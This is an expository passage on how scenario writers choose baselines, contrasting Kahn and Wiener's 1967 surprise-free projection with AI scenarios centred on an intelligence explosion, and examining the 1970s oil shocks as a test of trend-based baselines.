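# Surprise-free projection and discontinuity as baselines in technological scenarios

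## Projections, forecasts and baselines in scenario writing

A scenario is a connected account of one way the future might go. Armies write scenarios to think through possible wars, companies to test investments, and governments to plan for energy, climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody can develop every possible future in detail, so a writer usually works out one first and compares the others with it. This first future, called the baseline or central case, need not be the most probable one.

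In 1967 the American strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener chose as their baseline a "surprise-free" projection, which continued the trends of their day and deliberately left out disruptions. Some AI scenarios of the 2020s instead take a disruption as their central case. They describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better systems, and progress accelerates rapidly. Comparing the two choices requires distinguishing between "projection", "forecast" and "scenario", which writers and readers tend to use interchangeably.

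### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is a statement of what follows if certain conditions hold. If a city of one million people grows by 2 percent a year, it will have about 1.22 million in ten years. If the city shrinks instead, the projection is still correct, because it covered only what would happen at 2 percent growth. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, stresses that its projections rest on assumptions about future economies and technologies that "may or may not be realised" (IPCC, 2018).

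A forecast is what its author expects to happen, preferably with a probability. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a forecast as a projection that someone has branded "most likely". A curve can therefore change from a projection to a forecast without any change in its numbers.

Kahn took that step in 1962, when he was studying for the Pentagon whether Japan might build nuclear weapons. He noted that the Japanese economy was growing at about 8 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in nine years. He also judged that the growth would continue and make Japan the world's second-largest economy in the late 1970s, as Ken Weinstein recalled in Hudson Institute's *The Centenary of Herman Kahn*. The doubling time is arithmetic, but the judgement that growth would continue was a forecast, and it needed evidence that the arithmetic could not supply.

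A scenario contains more than a projection or a forecast. Kahn and Wiener, in a passage now online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, described it as an attempt to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. A projection of electricity demand can be a single line on a chart, but a scenario writer has to decide who builds the power stations, who pays for them and how voters react to the bills. Kahn and Wiener saw this as a benefit of the method because it forces analysts to deal with details they could otherwise avoid. They also denied that a scenario is a predictive device.

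Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to be right as a whole. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of being right on all ten. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that he and his colleagues tried to get the most important points right, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely.

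Practitioners have argued for decades about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Kahn saw no use for probabilities in his own scenarios, and a distinction he drew with his colleague Irwin Mann in 1957 helps to explain why. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the distinction to a survey of military planning methods. It separates "statistical" uncertainty, which comes from random fluctuation and can be calculated, from "real" uncertainty, which comes from differences in assumptions and objectives and can't be removed by calculation. On this view, assigning a percentage to a scenario set thirty years ahead is false precision.

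The best reply is Millett's (2009) *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, which draws on more than 100 projects for companies and governments. Millett reported that planners told to treat all scenarios as equal still favour the ones they find most interesting, often because they would like them to come true. Asking for probabilities makes planners defend their assumptions and consider likely futures they would rather dismiss. Millett still thought the numbers unsuitable for some organisations. But his observation is a problem for anyone who publishes a central case without saying how likely it is, because readers will supply their own probability, which will probably be too high.

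### What a baseline is for

A baseline can serve as a forecast, as a norm for comparison or as a planning assumption. Many disputes about whether a baseline was "wrong" are actually about which of these purposes it served.

The forecasting use is the most familiar: the baseline is the author's best guess, and it fails if events turn out otherwise.

The US federal budget baseline is an example of a norm for comparison. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, publishes it as a benchmark for evaluating proposed laws (CBO, 2026). In the February edition, CBO (2026) projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026 and federal debt of 120 percent of GDP in 2036, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. Congress seldom leaves those laws unchanged for ten years, so the totals may be far off, but the baseline can still be used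 to measure what a given change would add or subtract. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, for instance, four less favourable economic scenarios each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected deficit of $24.4 trillion over 2027–2036.

Climate researchers use baselines in the same way. IPCC (2014) describes its baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, as "counterfactual constructions" rather than predictions. Researchers leave new policy out so that they can measure its effect. A baseline that omits the most important development that might occur can be excellent for measuring that development's effect but poor as a forecast.

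A planning assumption is a future that an organisation prepares for, whether or not it is likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating forecasts of very capable AI as planning assumptions. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. These planners look for futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle without preparation, so a planning assumption may be very good even if it has a 10 percent chance of coming true.

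A hypothetical ferry company shows how much the three uses can differ. It carries one million passengers a year, and traffic has been growing by 3 percent a year. The planning office extends this trend to 1.34 million passengers in ten years. The government is considering a bridge that would leave the ferry with 200,000 passengers, and the company's own staff give the bridge a 40 percent chance of opening within the decade.

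The curve is sound as a norm for comparison. To estimate the effect of a fare cut, the office repeats the calculation with lower fares, gets 1.5 million passengers, and attributes 160,000 of them to the cut, provided that no bridge opens. As a forecast for a bank, the same curve would be misleading. It is still the most likely single outcome, at 60 percent, but it omits the 40 percent chance that a bridge opens and most of the traffic disappears, and the average over both outcomes is only about 880,000 passengers. Whether the curve is a good planning assumption depends on the plan. It is adequate for reserving a little extra space at the terminal, which costs almost nothing if the passengers fail to come. If the company is about to order a ship that takes thirty years to pay off, it should plan for the bridge, even though the bridge is less likely.

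### Jumps and changes of pace

A discontinuity is a departure from trend. It can be a sudden jump in level, after which the old rate of growth resumes, or a lasting change in the growth rate itself. Suppose a measure of a technology's performance starts at 100 and improves by 10 percent a year. In one scenario, it doubles overnight at the end of year 5 and then goes back to growing at 10 percent a year. In another, its growth rate rises to 30 percent a year at the end of year 5 and stays there.

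| End of year | Trend continues | Jump: doubles after year 5 | Change of rate: 30% a year after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 161, then 322 | 161 |
| 6 | 177 | 354 | 209 |
| 10 | 259 | 519 | 598 |
| 20 | 673 | 1,345 | 8,244 |

The jump delivers a little more than seven years of ordinary progress at once. Everyone notices it, and from then on the old trend line is too low by a factor of two. Moving the line up corrects the projection. The change of rate is harder to notice. After one year, performance is only 18 percent above trend, which an observer could attribute to noise or a good year. After fifteen years it is twelve times the trend, and no single shift of the line will correct the projection. An intelligence explosion is an extreme version of this second form of discontinuity, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising for a time.

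The cause of a break matters as well as its shape. A technical discontinuity changes what people are able to do, or how much labour and material they need to do it. A political or economic shock changes prices, supplies or permissions without changing technical knowledge. A new battery that halves the cost of storing electricity is a technical discontinuity, while an export ban that doubles the price of existing batteries is a political shock. The two could change battery sales by similar amounts, but a government can lift the ban the next year, while the knowledge of how to make the new battery will remain. The warning signs also differ. Sarma and colleagues want AI laboratories to track how much of their own research AI systems are automating, as the most relevant early indicator of a technical break, but this would not help forecasters anticipate a war over Taiwan.

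A projection can be accurate about technology and wrong about the economy, or the reverse, so a fair assessment has to judge the two separately. The oil shocks that upset several of Kahn and Wiener's assumptions in the 1970s were political and economic, whereas the intelligence explosion is a technical hypothesis. How a trend-based baseline fared during the oil shocks is therefore only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion.

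### The most likely date and the middle date

When the baseline contains an event, such as the arrival of an AI system that can do AI research unaided, the writer has to choose a date for it. The two obvious choices are the mode, which is the single most likely date, and the median, which is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

For a symmetrical spread of dates with a single peak, the mode and the median are the same. Forecasts of new technology are rarely symmetrical. An event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today, but unforeseen obstacles can delay it for decades, so the distribution is right-skewed, with most of the probability in the near years and a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the other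 45 percent thinly over later decades, with some left over for "never". The mode is 2028. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50 percent. A scenario that places the event in 2028 uses the most likely year, but the forecast gives a 70 percent chance that the event will come later or not at all.

The median and the mode can also move independently. If the forecaster grows more doubtful and shifts five percentage points from 2029 and five from 2030 into the tail, the median moves beyond 2030 but the mode stays at 2028.

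While the team was writing *AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors. The team kept the scenario at 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team later objected that the Washington Post had compared their old modal date with Kokotajlo's new median. Comparing a mode with a median can show a delay even when the forecaster has not changed his mind.

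### Kahn, RAND and the Hudson Institute

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was a physicist and mathematician who in 1947 joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. As Fosbrook recounts, he specialised in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of an outcome by repeating a calculation many times with random inputs, but he came to distrust it for policy questions. Analysts often had to simplify a problem so much to make it computable that the answer was less useful than a reasonable intuitive judgement. From the late 1950s RAND analysts wrote scenarios to explore how wars might start and escalate, which their quantitative methods handled poorly. Kahn became famous with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), left RAND, and took the scenario method to the Hudson Institute, which he founded in 1961 with the defence analyst Max Singer and the mathematician Donald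 Brennan. In May 1964 Hudson opened a Futures Program that applied the method to economic and social questions, and corporations paid between $5,000 and $25,000 to join. A year later Kahn joined the Commission on the Year 2000, which the sociologist Daniel Bell led for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The commission paid Hudson for a set of scenarios, which Kahn and Wiener published in 1967 as *The Year 2000*.

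Kahn's earlier war scenarios were full of crises and provocations. In their scenarios for the year 2000, he and Wiener started by assuming no surprises, although they warned in the same book that "we should expect to go on being surprised". Half a century later, some writers on AI built their scenarios around a surprise. When a technology may change abruptly, is the continued trend or the break a better baseline, and does that depend on what the baseline is for?

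## Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection of 1967

Kahn and Wiener explained how they built their baseline in *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, an article that appeared a few months before their book. The Commission on the Year 2000 published it with other working papers in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the summer issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The issue also contains records of the commission's debates, and essays by other members, several of whom distrusted such baselines.

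Kahn and Wiener wanted to avoid two mistakes. They thought that scientists, engineers and managers often overestimate how much a new technology will change society, while people more attached to the cultural heritage rely too heavily on continuity. They wanted to separate what changes from what continues, and to find what is continuous in the changes themselves. A trend in their sense is therefore a regular change, and projecting it over thirty-three years can lead to a world quite unlike the present one.

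### The multifold trend

They began with thirteen long-run tendencies of Western society, most of which they traced back for centuries. Together these make up what they called the basic multifold trend:

1. Cultures become more "Sensate", meaning worldly, secular and practical.
2. Elites become more middle-class, bureaucratic, merit-based and democratic, and perhaps more nationalistic.
3. Scientific and technical knowledge accumulates.
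4. Societies organise change itself, through research, development and the spread of innovations.
5. Industry and modern ways of life spread around the world.
6. Affluence grows and, more recently, so does leisure.
7. Population grows.
8. Farming, mining and other primary occupations lose importance.
9. Cities grow and begin to merge into "megalopolises".
10. Literacy and education spread.
11. The capacity for mass destruction increases.
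12. The pace of change increases.
13. All these tendencies become more universal.

The list in the book, *The Year 2000*, is nearly identical, except that it puts cities before occupations and adds manufacturing to the occupations in decline.

The word "Sensate" comes from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who classified cultures by their art, their idea of truth and their form of government. Kahn and Wiener traced the Sensate tendency back seven or eight centuries, but noted that the Reformation, Puritan England, Stalinism and Nazism had each run against it for a time. They considered the thirteen elements of their projection very likely to continue until 2000, yet a few pages later they called it an open question whether the Sensate tendency would. Their own history justifies the hesitation, because a tendency that is plain over eight centuries can still fail for several decades, and the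 projection covered no more than that.

The twelfth item implies that if the pace of change has been increasing, it will continue to increase. A surprise-free future in this sense therefore includes some acceleration rather than constant rates throughout.

Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection includes a great deal of new technology. They listed one hundred areas in which innovation would "almost certainly occur" before 2000, each important enough in their view to make a significant change by itself. The list includes lasers, stronger structural materials, some control of the weather, recoverable rocket boosters, permanent bases on the Moon and programmed dreams, and many entries concern computers. They regarded the first 25 as fairly clear progress. They considered the next 25 controversial and thought many people would want governments to restrain some of them, including new techniques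 of surveillance and cheap weapons for all-out war. They added the last fifty partly to show how easily one could reach a hundred.

### What they ruled out, and what they let in

After listing the trends, Kahn and Wiener ruled out the events most likely to break them. For the "old" nations (about 55 states that had existed more or less continuously since at least the First World War), they assumed no major change from invasion and war, civil strife and revolution, famine and pestilence, despotism, natural disaster, or "depression or economic stagnation". They also left out cheap doomsday weapons, a resurgence of Communism or revival of Fascism, new religions and other mass movements, and the psychological upset that new techniques and ideas might cause.

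Some of the surprises that Kahn and Wiener excluded would have been welcome, such as an economically dynamic China growing by 10 percent a year and the development of the United Nations or other worldwide organisations. The projection did allow for much turmoil in the roughly 80 "new" nations, most of them former colonies. Kahn and Wiener therefore assumed a quiet third of a century for the established states, with continuing trouble elsewhere.

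Nearly everything on Kahn and Wiener's list of exclusions is a political or economic shock. New weapons are the only specific technical development they excluded, and they kept all of the hundred innovations. They evidently did not regard a technical breakthrough as a surprise, so long as established societies absorbed it without upheaval. The label "surprise-free" is therefore a little misleading for anyone who wants to know how to treat an abrupt technology.

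Kahn and Wiener left out economic stagnation partly because they believed that almost all governments, Communist as well as capitalist, with the possible exception of China's, were learning to keep their economies reasonably stable and growing. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman, "We are all Keynesians today", referring to the doctrine that governments can moderate booms and slumps through their own spending and taxes. They wrote that they would have been less optimistic if the post-war decades had swung as violently as the years between the wars. The omission was partly a simplification, which only had to be useful, but it also rested on a belief about economic policy that could turn out to be false, as the stagflation of the 1970s would suggest.

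Kahn and Wiener made one explicit exception to the rule against surprises, the possible emergence of a "post-industrial society". They used Daniel Bell's term for a society with about fifty times the income per person of a pre-industrial one. Most people in such a society provide services, many of them to other service providers. Business firms are no longer the main source of innovation, everyone has an effective minimum income, and people care less about work, achievement and advancement.

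This is a large change to allow into a surprise-free projection, but it involves no discontinuity in the growth of income. Income rises steadily until people are rich enough to want different things, and the society then changes in kind. Kahn and Wiener thought that about $4,000 per person would be enough for this change in Britain or Scandinavia, but that the United States would have to be richer because people there expected more.

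The exception creates a difficulty for the rest of the projection. If people lose interest in work and stop treating efficiency as a primary concern, growth may slow, and the trend will have undermined itself. In the article, Kahn and Wiener did not explain how the erosion of the work ethic fitted with the high growth they expected over the same years.

### Adjusting the trends by theory

Economists used the term "naive projection" for a simple continuation of current trends. Kahn and Wiener described their surprise-free projection as similar in spirit but more complex, because they adjusted it for the evidence and theory that shaped expectations at the time. For world population in 2000, a naive projection gave about 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free projection gave 6.4 billion. Average annual growth differs by only about a third of a percentage point between the two, so slightly lower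 assumed birth rates are enough to produce the gap of 800 million. Kahn and Wiener assumed that population growth would usually slow, but they did not explain their reasoning for the figure.

Kahn and Wiener also used theory in their country figures. On a chart of economic output against population, they drew an ellipse around each country's expected position in 2000 to show the uncertainty. The ellipses for China and India slope backward, with higher output at lower populations, because Kahn and Wiener thought these countries would be more likely to grow fast economically if they limited their populations.

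Their colleagues on the commission did not agree on what the accepted theory was. The political scientist Karl Deutsch expected most peasants in Asia and Africa to keep their reproductive habits until well into the next century, because he thought it extremely difficult to make a peasant change any habit. The oceanographer Roger Revelle disagreed, saying that Indian villagers had quickly adopted new kinds of farming when they moved into the Punjab and that many already felt a need for smaller families. He thought a marked fall in birth rates depended mainly on getting knowledge and equipment to them. A 1964 RAND survey of experts had put world population in 2000 at 5.1 billion, while the social scientist Fred Iklé thought seven or eight billion more likely. All these figures appear in *Toward the Year 2000*, and any of them could have been presented as the surprise-free projection. Adjusting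 the projection for theory made it better informed, but also dependent on whose expectations the writers took as standard.

Theory can also widen an estimate. Revelle distinguished between projecting a trend without asking about its causes, forming a hypothesis about the causes, and stating what one would like to happen. He used carbon dioxide as an example. By simple extrapolation, the air in 2000 would contain about 25 percent more of it than in 1900. Estimating the effect on the climate required a theory, and what scientists understood in 1965 allowed a warming from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, replaced one number for world population with another and gave no range.

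### The Standard World and its variations

Kahn and Wiener combined the adjusted trends into the Standard World, a more or less coherent picture of the year 2000 that they called their "least improbable" future. Trends projected separately can contain contradictions that nobody notices until someone tries to fit them into a single world. The economist Wassily Leontief had told the commission that if its members each projected their own trends, they would discover that the trends could not coexist. He considered the exercise useful because these conflicts would show where societies had to adjust.

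Kahn and Wiener sorted the countries of the Standard World by income. The table gives their groups, with output per person in 1965 dollars.

| Group in 2000 | Approximate annual output per person | Population (millions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly post-industrial | Over $4,000, up to $16,000 | 720 | United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain |
| Early post-industrial | Lower part of the same range | 575 | Soviet Union, Italy, Poland |
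| Mass-consumption | $1,500 to $4,000 or somewhat more | 620 | Spain, Mexico, South Korea |
| Mature industrial | $600 to $1,500 | 500 | Parts of Latin America, Asia and the Arab world |
| Large and partially industrialised | $200 to $600 | 3,100 | China, India, Brazil |
| Pre-industrial, or small and partially industrialised | $50 to $600 | 750 | Much of Africa |

Kahn and Wiener described this ranking as impressionistic and on the whole optimistic, and did not care to defend its exact order. They projected that more than 90 percent of humanity would live in countries that had escaped the historical range of $50 to $200 per person, although the absolute gap between rich and poor countries would have widened "abysmally".

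The Standard World includes many details that trend extrapolation could not supply. Almost a quarter of Americans would live in "Boswash", an urban strip from Boston to Washington, and many of the rest in "Chipitts" around the Great Lakes and "Sansan" on the Californian coast. Ships would move freely without naval protection. Few borders between the old nations would change, and general stability would keep most of those nations secure with little effort of their own. Rich countries would depend less on access to cheap raw materials, an expectation that the oil embargo of 1973 soon tested.

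Kahn and Wiener then constructed eight "canonical variations", or standard alternatives. Two describe a more integrated world, with arms control and close consultation among governments. One of these emphasizes stability and the other development. Three describe a more inward-looking world, almost as prosperous but with little coordination. The last three describe a world in greater disarray, with more violence but still no large war between the main powers. In each of these two groups of three, one variation has Communism weakening, another has Communism gaining while democracies lose confidence, and the third has Europe or Japan as the dynamic force.

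The eight variations differ in their politics, but in all of them Kahn and Wiener assumed more or less sustained economic growth among the major nations for the period as a whole. They remarked that an integrated world might reasonably grow faster than a disorderly one, but added that this was by no means inevitable. The Standard World also assumed continued growth, so a planner who used only these nine futures could study a stronger Japan or a weaker Soviet bloc, but not a long stagnation. Kahn and Wiener covered a major depression and an economically stagnating world outside the standard set, in a late chapter of "nightmares."

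Kahn and Wiener admitted that the variations were also artificially tidy. They wrote that only a "Procrustean theory" could fit even the next ten or fifteen years to a single theme, and that reality would probably alternate between several. They kept the themes apart to make comparison easier.

### Why they started without surprises

Kahn and Wiener's main reason was their view that, over a long period, the curve of probabilities often looks very flat, with no particular course of events much likelier than another. They compared this position with that of Buridan's ass, which, in the philosophical puzzle, starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. To explore any future, they argued, one must make "almost arbitrary choices" among possibilities that are equally plausible, important and interesting.

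The surprise-free projection seemed to Kahn and Wiener less surprising than any other specific future. For a sceptic, they wrote, its chief use might be as a "norm for comparison and disagreement". Someone who expects a depression can say where it enters the Standard World and what changes as a result, which is easier than arguing about the year 2000 in general.

Kahn and Wiener immediately conceded that a thirty-three-year period without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising. Such a future can still be more likely than any other single future. Suppose there are twelve possible disruptions, each with an independent 15 percent chance of occurring by 2000. The chance that none occurs is 0.85 to the twelfth power, or about 14 percent. The chance that only one particular disruption occurs is about 2.5 percent, and any particular combination of two or more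 is less likely still. The future without disruptions is therefore the most likely one by a wide margin, although there is an 86 percent chance that it will not happen.

A surprise-free future is a convenient baseline for comparing other futures, since each of them is the same world with something added. It would usually be wrong as a forecast, although nobody could say in advance which future would happen instead.

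Iklé also used Buridan's ass in his essay for the commission, but he was less comfortable with it. In *Toward the Year 2000* he described "Buridan's-ass predictions", which people make to overcome indecision and which have to invent a difference between alternatives where none is visible. Tossing a coin would work as well, and anyone who tosses a coin knows that it predicts nothing. The danger comes after the choice, because psychologists had found that people who choose between equally attractive options tend to exaggerate the merits of the one they picked and play down information against it. Kahn and Wiener admitted that their choice was nearly arbitrary, but an admission on one page gives little protection against this bias once an institute has filled a book with details of the chosen future.

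Kahn and Wiener also tested the method on the past by asking what a surprise-free projection would have looked like in 1900 and in 1933. A forecaster in 1900 would have seen a world under Western domination, with Britain and France in relative decline and Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan on the rise. Parliamentary government and Christianity were advancing, and almost every class in the West was confident of progress. By 1933 the world had gone through the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of Communism and Fascism, and the Great Depression, and physicists and psychologists had overturned much of what educated Victorians believed. A forecaster in 1933 would have missed the Second World War, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, nuclear weapons, the Cold War and the end of the colonial empires. Kahn and Wiener thought probably no individual or research group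 would have predicted most of this at either date.

The record is a little better than it looks, because a projector in 1900 would have been right about which powers were rising, though he would have missed how they rose and how much was lost in the process. The record is more awkward for the 1967 projection, because a projector in 1933 would not have foreseen the steady growth since 1945, which Kahn and Wiener considered perhaps the most significant feature of the middle third of the century. That growth had lasted about twenty years when they extended it by another thirty-three. They also described an earlier period of then unprecedented growth, the *belle époque* from 1901 to 1913, which ended with the outbreak of war.

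### A best estimate for the American economy

The figures for the United States show how difficult it was to keep a norm for comparison separate from a forecast. In 1965 American gross national product (GNP), the value of everything that a country's residents produce in a year, was about $692 billion. For 2000, Kahn and Wiener gave a range of "reasonable uncertainty" that ran from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, in 1965 dollars. The growth rate that each figure requires follows from the formula for compound growth over 35 years:

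- Low end: (1,500 / 692)^(1/35) − 1 ≈ 2.2 percent a year
- High end: (4,000 / 692)^(1/35) − 1 ≈ 5.1 percent a year

The economy roughly doubles at the low end of the range and becomes almost six times as large at the high end. Kahn and Wiener placed their "best estimate" close to the high end.

Another essay in the same issue offers a way to check how demanding that was. Donald Schon, who had led a federal task force on technological forecasting, considered it reasonably safe to say that output per worker would rise by 2.5 to 3.5 percent a year over the next ten years. In Kahn and Wiener's table of countries, the population of the United States grows from 195 million in 1965 to 320 million in 2000, or about 1.4 percent a year. If the number of workers grew at the same rate and Schon's range held for all 35 years, GNP in 2000 would be between about $2,700 billion and $3,800 billion. A best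 estimate near the top of Kahn and Wiener's range therefore required output per worker to grow at close to Schon's highest rate for 35 years, although he had considered his range reasonably safe for only ten. It also required the same proportion of Americans to keep working, even though Kahn and Wiener projected that they would care less about work.

It is fair to judge Kahn and Wiener's GNP numbers as forecasts, because they gave a best estimate, a range of uncertainty and no alternative without growth. They also described the positions on the chart as the points that the ten countries "seem most likely to reach". One possible defence is that the GNP figure was conditional and applied only if none of the listed disruptions occurred. The chart is headed "surprise-free", and most of the disruptions would have reduced American output, so a conditional estimate ought to be higher than an unconditional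 one. But the text presents the positions as likely outcomes. Kahn and Wiener's claim to be offering only a norm for comparison is convincing for the political side of the Standard World, where they said that the choice was nearly arbitrary and provided eight alternatives.

### The commission's doubts about baselines

The commission debated baselines in 1965, two years before the article appeared. Kahn took part, and several of the objections raised there apply directly to the projection he and Wiener later published.

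Revelle gave an example of readers ignoring a projection's condition. In 1935, federal planners projected that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990, but it already had about 190 million in 1965. The man who organised the work had said the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. According to Revelle, "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider." The conditional projection was never refuted, but it misled people. The surprise-free projection depended on a dozen or so kinds of event not happening, and its detailed result gave readers more reason to forget those conditions.

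Bell, the chairman, was ambivalent. He valued a baseline as what he called a "prospective experiment". The commission would write down a hypothetical future, and if the real year 2000 looked different, its successors could find out what had intervened. This works only if the baseline correctly describes what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe. If American GNP in 2000 fell short of the best estimate, a historian would still have to decide whether a disruption had reduced growth or the estimate had been too high from the start.

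Bell also distrusted the usual way of constructing such a future. He had taken part in Futuribles, Bertrand de Jouvenel's French project on the study of the future, and reported that its members came to distrust extrapolation "for anything but the barest kind of baseline". He preferred the practice of demographers, who publish high, middle and low figures and say what each assumes. In his summary of the debate, he added that focusing on a single picture might close off other paths that people would prefer.

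Bell objected to the method more than to the expectation of continuity. In his introduction to *Toward the Year 2000*, he predicted that everyday life in the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different from it. He thought that most social change came from the spread of existing goods and privileges. For example, the share of young Americans who went to college rose from 14 percent in 1939 to 42 percent in 1965. No invention caused this growth, yet its scale created new problems for universities, which an extrapolation could miss even if it predicted the number of students correctly.

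Some evidence supported trend extrapolation. Iklé had gone back to *Recent Social Trends*, a 1933 report for the US president that relied on extrapolating statistical series. He found its methods excellent and its projections similar to those of his own day, with only adolescents and beatniks missing. Bell agreed that it already covered many problems of their day, including urban growth and education. That is a fair result for extrapolation over about three decades, nearly the span that Kahn and Wiener attempted. But the report dealt with domestic social questions, and the greatest surprises of those decades came from war and international politics.

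Iklé warned the commission against concentrating on a single baseline, because baselines date quickly. He said the RAND survey already looked a little foolish, though it was only about a year old. It had placed defences against long-range missiles near the end of the century, when they were due in 1967. He noted in his essay that between June 1963 and January 1964, RAND's experts had considerably lowered their estimate of the chance of a major war within twenty-five years. A treaty banning most nuclear tests had come into being in the meantime, but one treaty is weak evidence about the next quarter of a century. Iklé thought the commission was also following current opinion, since its agenda was almost the same as the domestic programme President Johnson had announced the year before. Anyone who defines a surprise as a departure from current expectations will adopt the current mood as well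 as current knowledge.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had also noticed that the RAND survey's panels on politics and society simply extended recent trends, predicting that easing tensions would ease further and growing populations would keep growing. The science panel made startling predictions, such as control over human genetics, that would probably overturn many of those trends if they came true. Pool wanted forecasters to link the two kinds of prediction. Kahn and Wiener's article does not link them either. Their hundred innovations include cheap and reliable birth control and a substantial increase in life expectancy, both of which bear directly on population, but they did not say how either affected the figure of 6.4 billion.

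In his essay, Schon explains why that link is hard to make. He divided technological change into invention, first use, and spread, and observed that most forecasters deal only with the spread of things that already exist. Those who try to anticipate invention often use "envelope curves", a technique that Robert Ayres of Kahn's Hudson Institute had helped develop. The forecaster plots a quantity such as the top speed of transport over a century or more, extends the curve, and assumes that someone will invent whatever is needed to stay on it. Schon objected that such a forecast is nearly impossible to refute, because if the real curve bends, the forecaster can always say he should have plotted a different quantity.

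More generally, Schon knew of no adequate theory of technological change, so forecasters extended a few variables and corrected the result by intuition. He argued that they could not justify this by observing that a pattern had held in the past, because the question was whether the future would resemble the past. The problem is worst where trends interact. He compared the forecaster to a meteorologist who can track two weather fronts fairly accurately but cannot say what will happen when they collide. Many such interactions are possible in a multifold trend with thirteen elements and a hundred innovations.

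Schon did not want people to stop forecasting, because any decision about research, training or investment already contains assumptions about the future. At the commission's meeting he had told his colleagues that they would certainly be wrong, and that they should ask how to be "wrong effectively". In his essay he recommended preferring policies that can succeed without a specific and accurate forecast of the distant future. A government can run unemployment insurance without knowing how many people will claim it, or when, or where, but to run a training programme it has to know which jobs will exist by the time the trainees finish.

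## The oil shocks, stagflation and the outcome in 2000

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, six years into the thirty-three that Kahn and Wiener had projected. Within two weeks, Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait raised the price of oil, cut production and placed an embargo on countries they considered hostile, as the historian Nuno Luis Madureira recounts in Bösch and Graf's *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (2014). The price of crude oil soon quadrupled, and it rose sharply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Both times the industrial countries went through "stagflation", a combination of stagnant output, rising unemployment and rapid inflation.

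The table shows the two episodes in official US figures. The prices refiners paid for imported crude come from the Energy Information Administration, consumer prices and unemployment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and output from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| Year | Imported crude (dollars a barrel) | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Growth of real output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
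| 1973 | 4 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 1974 | 13 | 11.0 | 5.6 | −0.5 |
| 1975 | 14 | 9.1 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| 1979 | 22 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 1980 | 34 | 13.5 | 7.1 | −0.3 |

The price of oil jumped to a new level twice. Economic growth slowed less noticeably but for longer. American output grew by almost 4 percent a year from 1965 to 1973 and by a little over 3 percent a year from then until 2000.

### Excluded events and mistaken beliefs

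Kahn and Wiener had listed "depression or economic stagnation" among the events they excluded, so on a generous reading the 1970s brought only a surprise they had openly set aside. This explains part of the failure, but not how the trouble started or why governments could not stop it.

The war itself was compatible with the surprise-free projection. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener classed Egypt as a "new" nation and expected much turmoil among the new nations, but they wrongly assumed that this turmoil would do little harm to the old ones. This assumption rested on their argument that rich countries would depend less on cheap and convenient raw materials as more people worked in services. But service economies still need oil for heating and transport, and oil can be very hard to replace within a few months even when it accounts for a small part of an economy's spending.

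They also believed that governments had learned to keep their economies stable and growing. The accepted remedy for a slump was to spend more or tax less, and for inflation it was the opposite. When unemployment and prices rose together, each remedy made the other problem worse.

A better list of surprises would have helped only a little, because Kahn and Wiener were already quite good at naming surprises but did too little with them. They could have added inflation, which the list does not mention, or an agreement among oil exporters to restrict supply. But the list already included stagnation, and they didn't use it in any of their eight standard variations. It also included an economically dynamic China growing by 10 percent a year, and China grew at close to that rate in the 1980s and 1990s.

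A list of events could not have corrected the two beliefs, because neither is an event. To find such errors, a writer has to take each reason for expecting the baseline and work out what would follow if it were false. Kahn and Wiener came close when they admitted that their confidence about growth depended on the success of economic policy, but they did not describe a world in which that policy stopped working.

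### What analysts could have known before October 1973

Madureira wanted to find out whether anyone had come close to anticipating the crisis. He compared the expectations of Western governments, oil companies and electricity producers with what was happening in the Middle East.

Most official planners expected the price of oil to rise with general inflation. Some allowed for an additional 1.5 percent a year, or 5 percent in the worst case. They thought $3 to $4.50 a barrel, in 1971 prices, was reasonable for 1985. A few officials were already calling the standard forecast the "rosy view". After the two shocks, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) charged an average of about $10 a barrel in 1971 prices.

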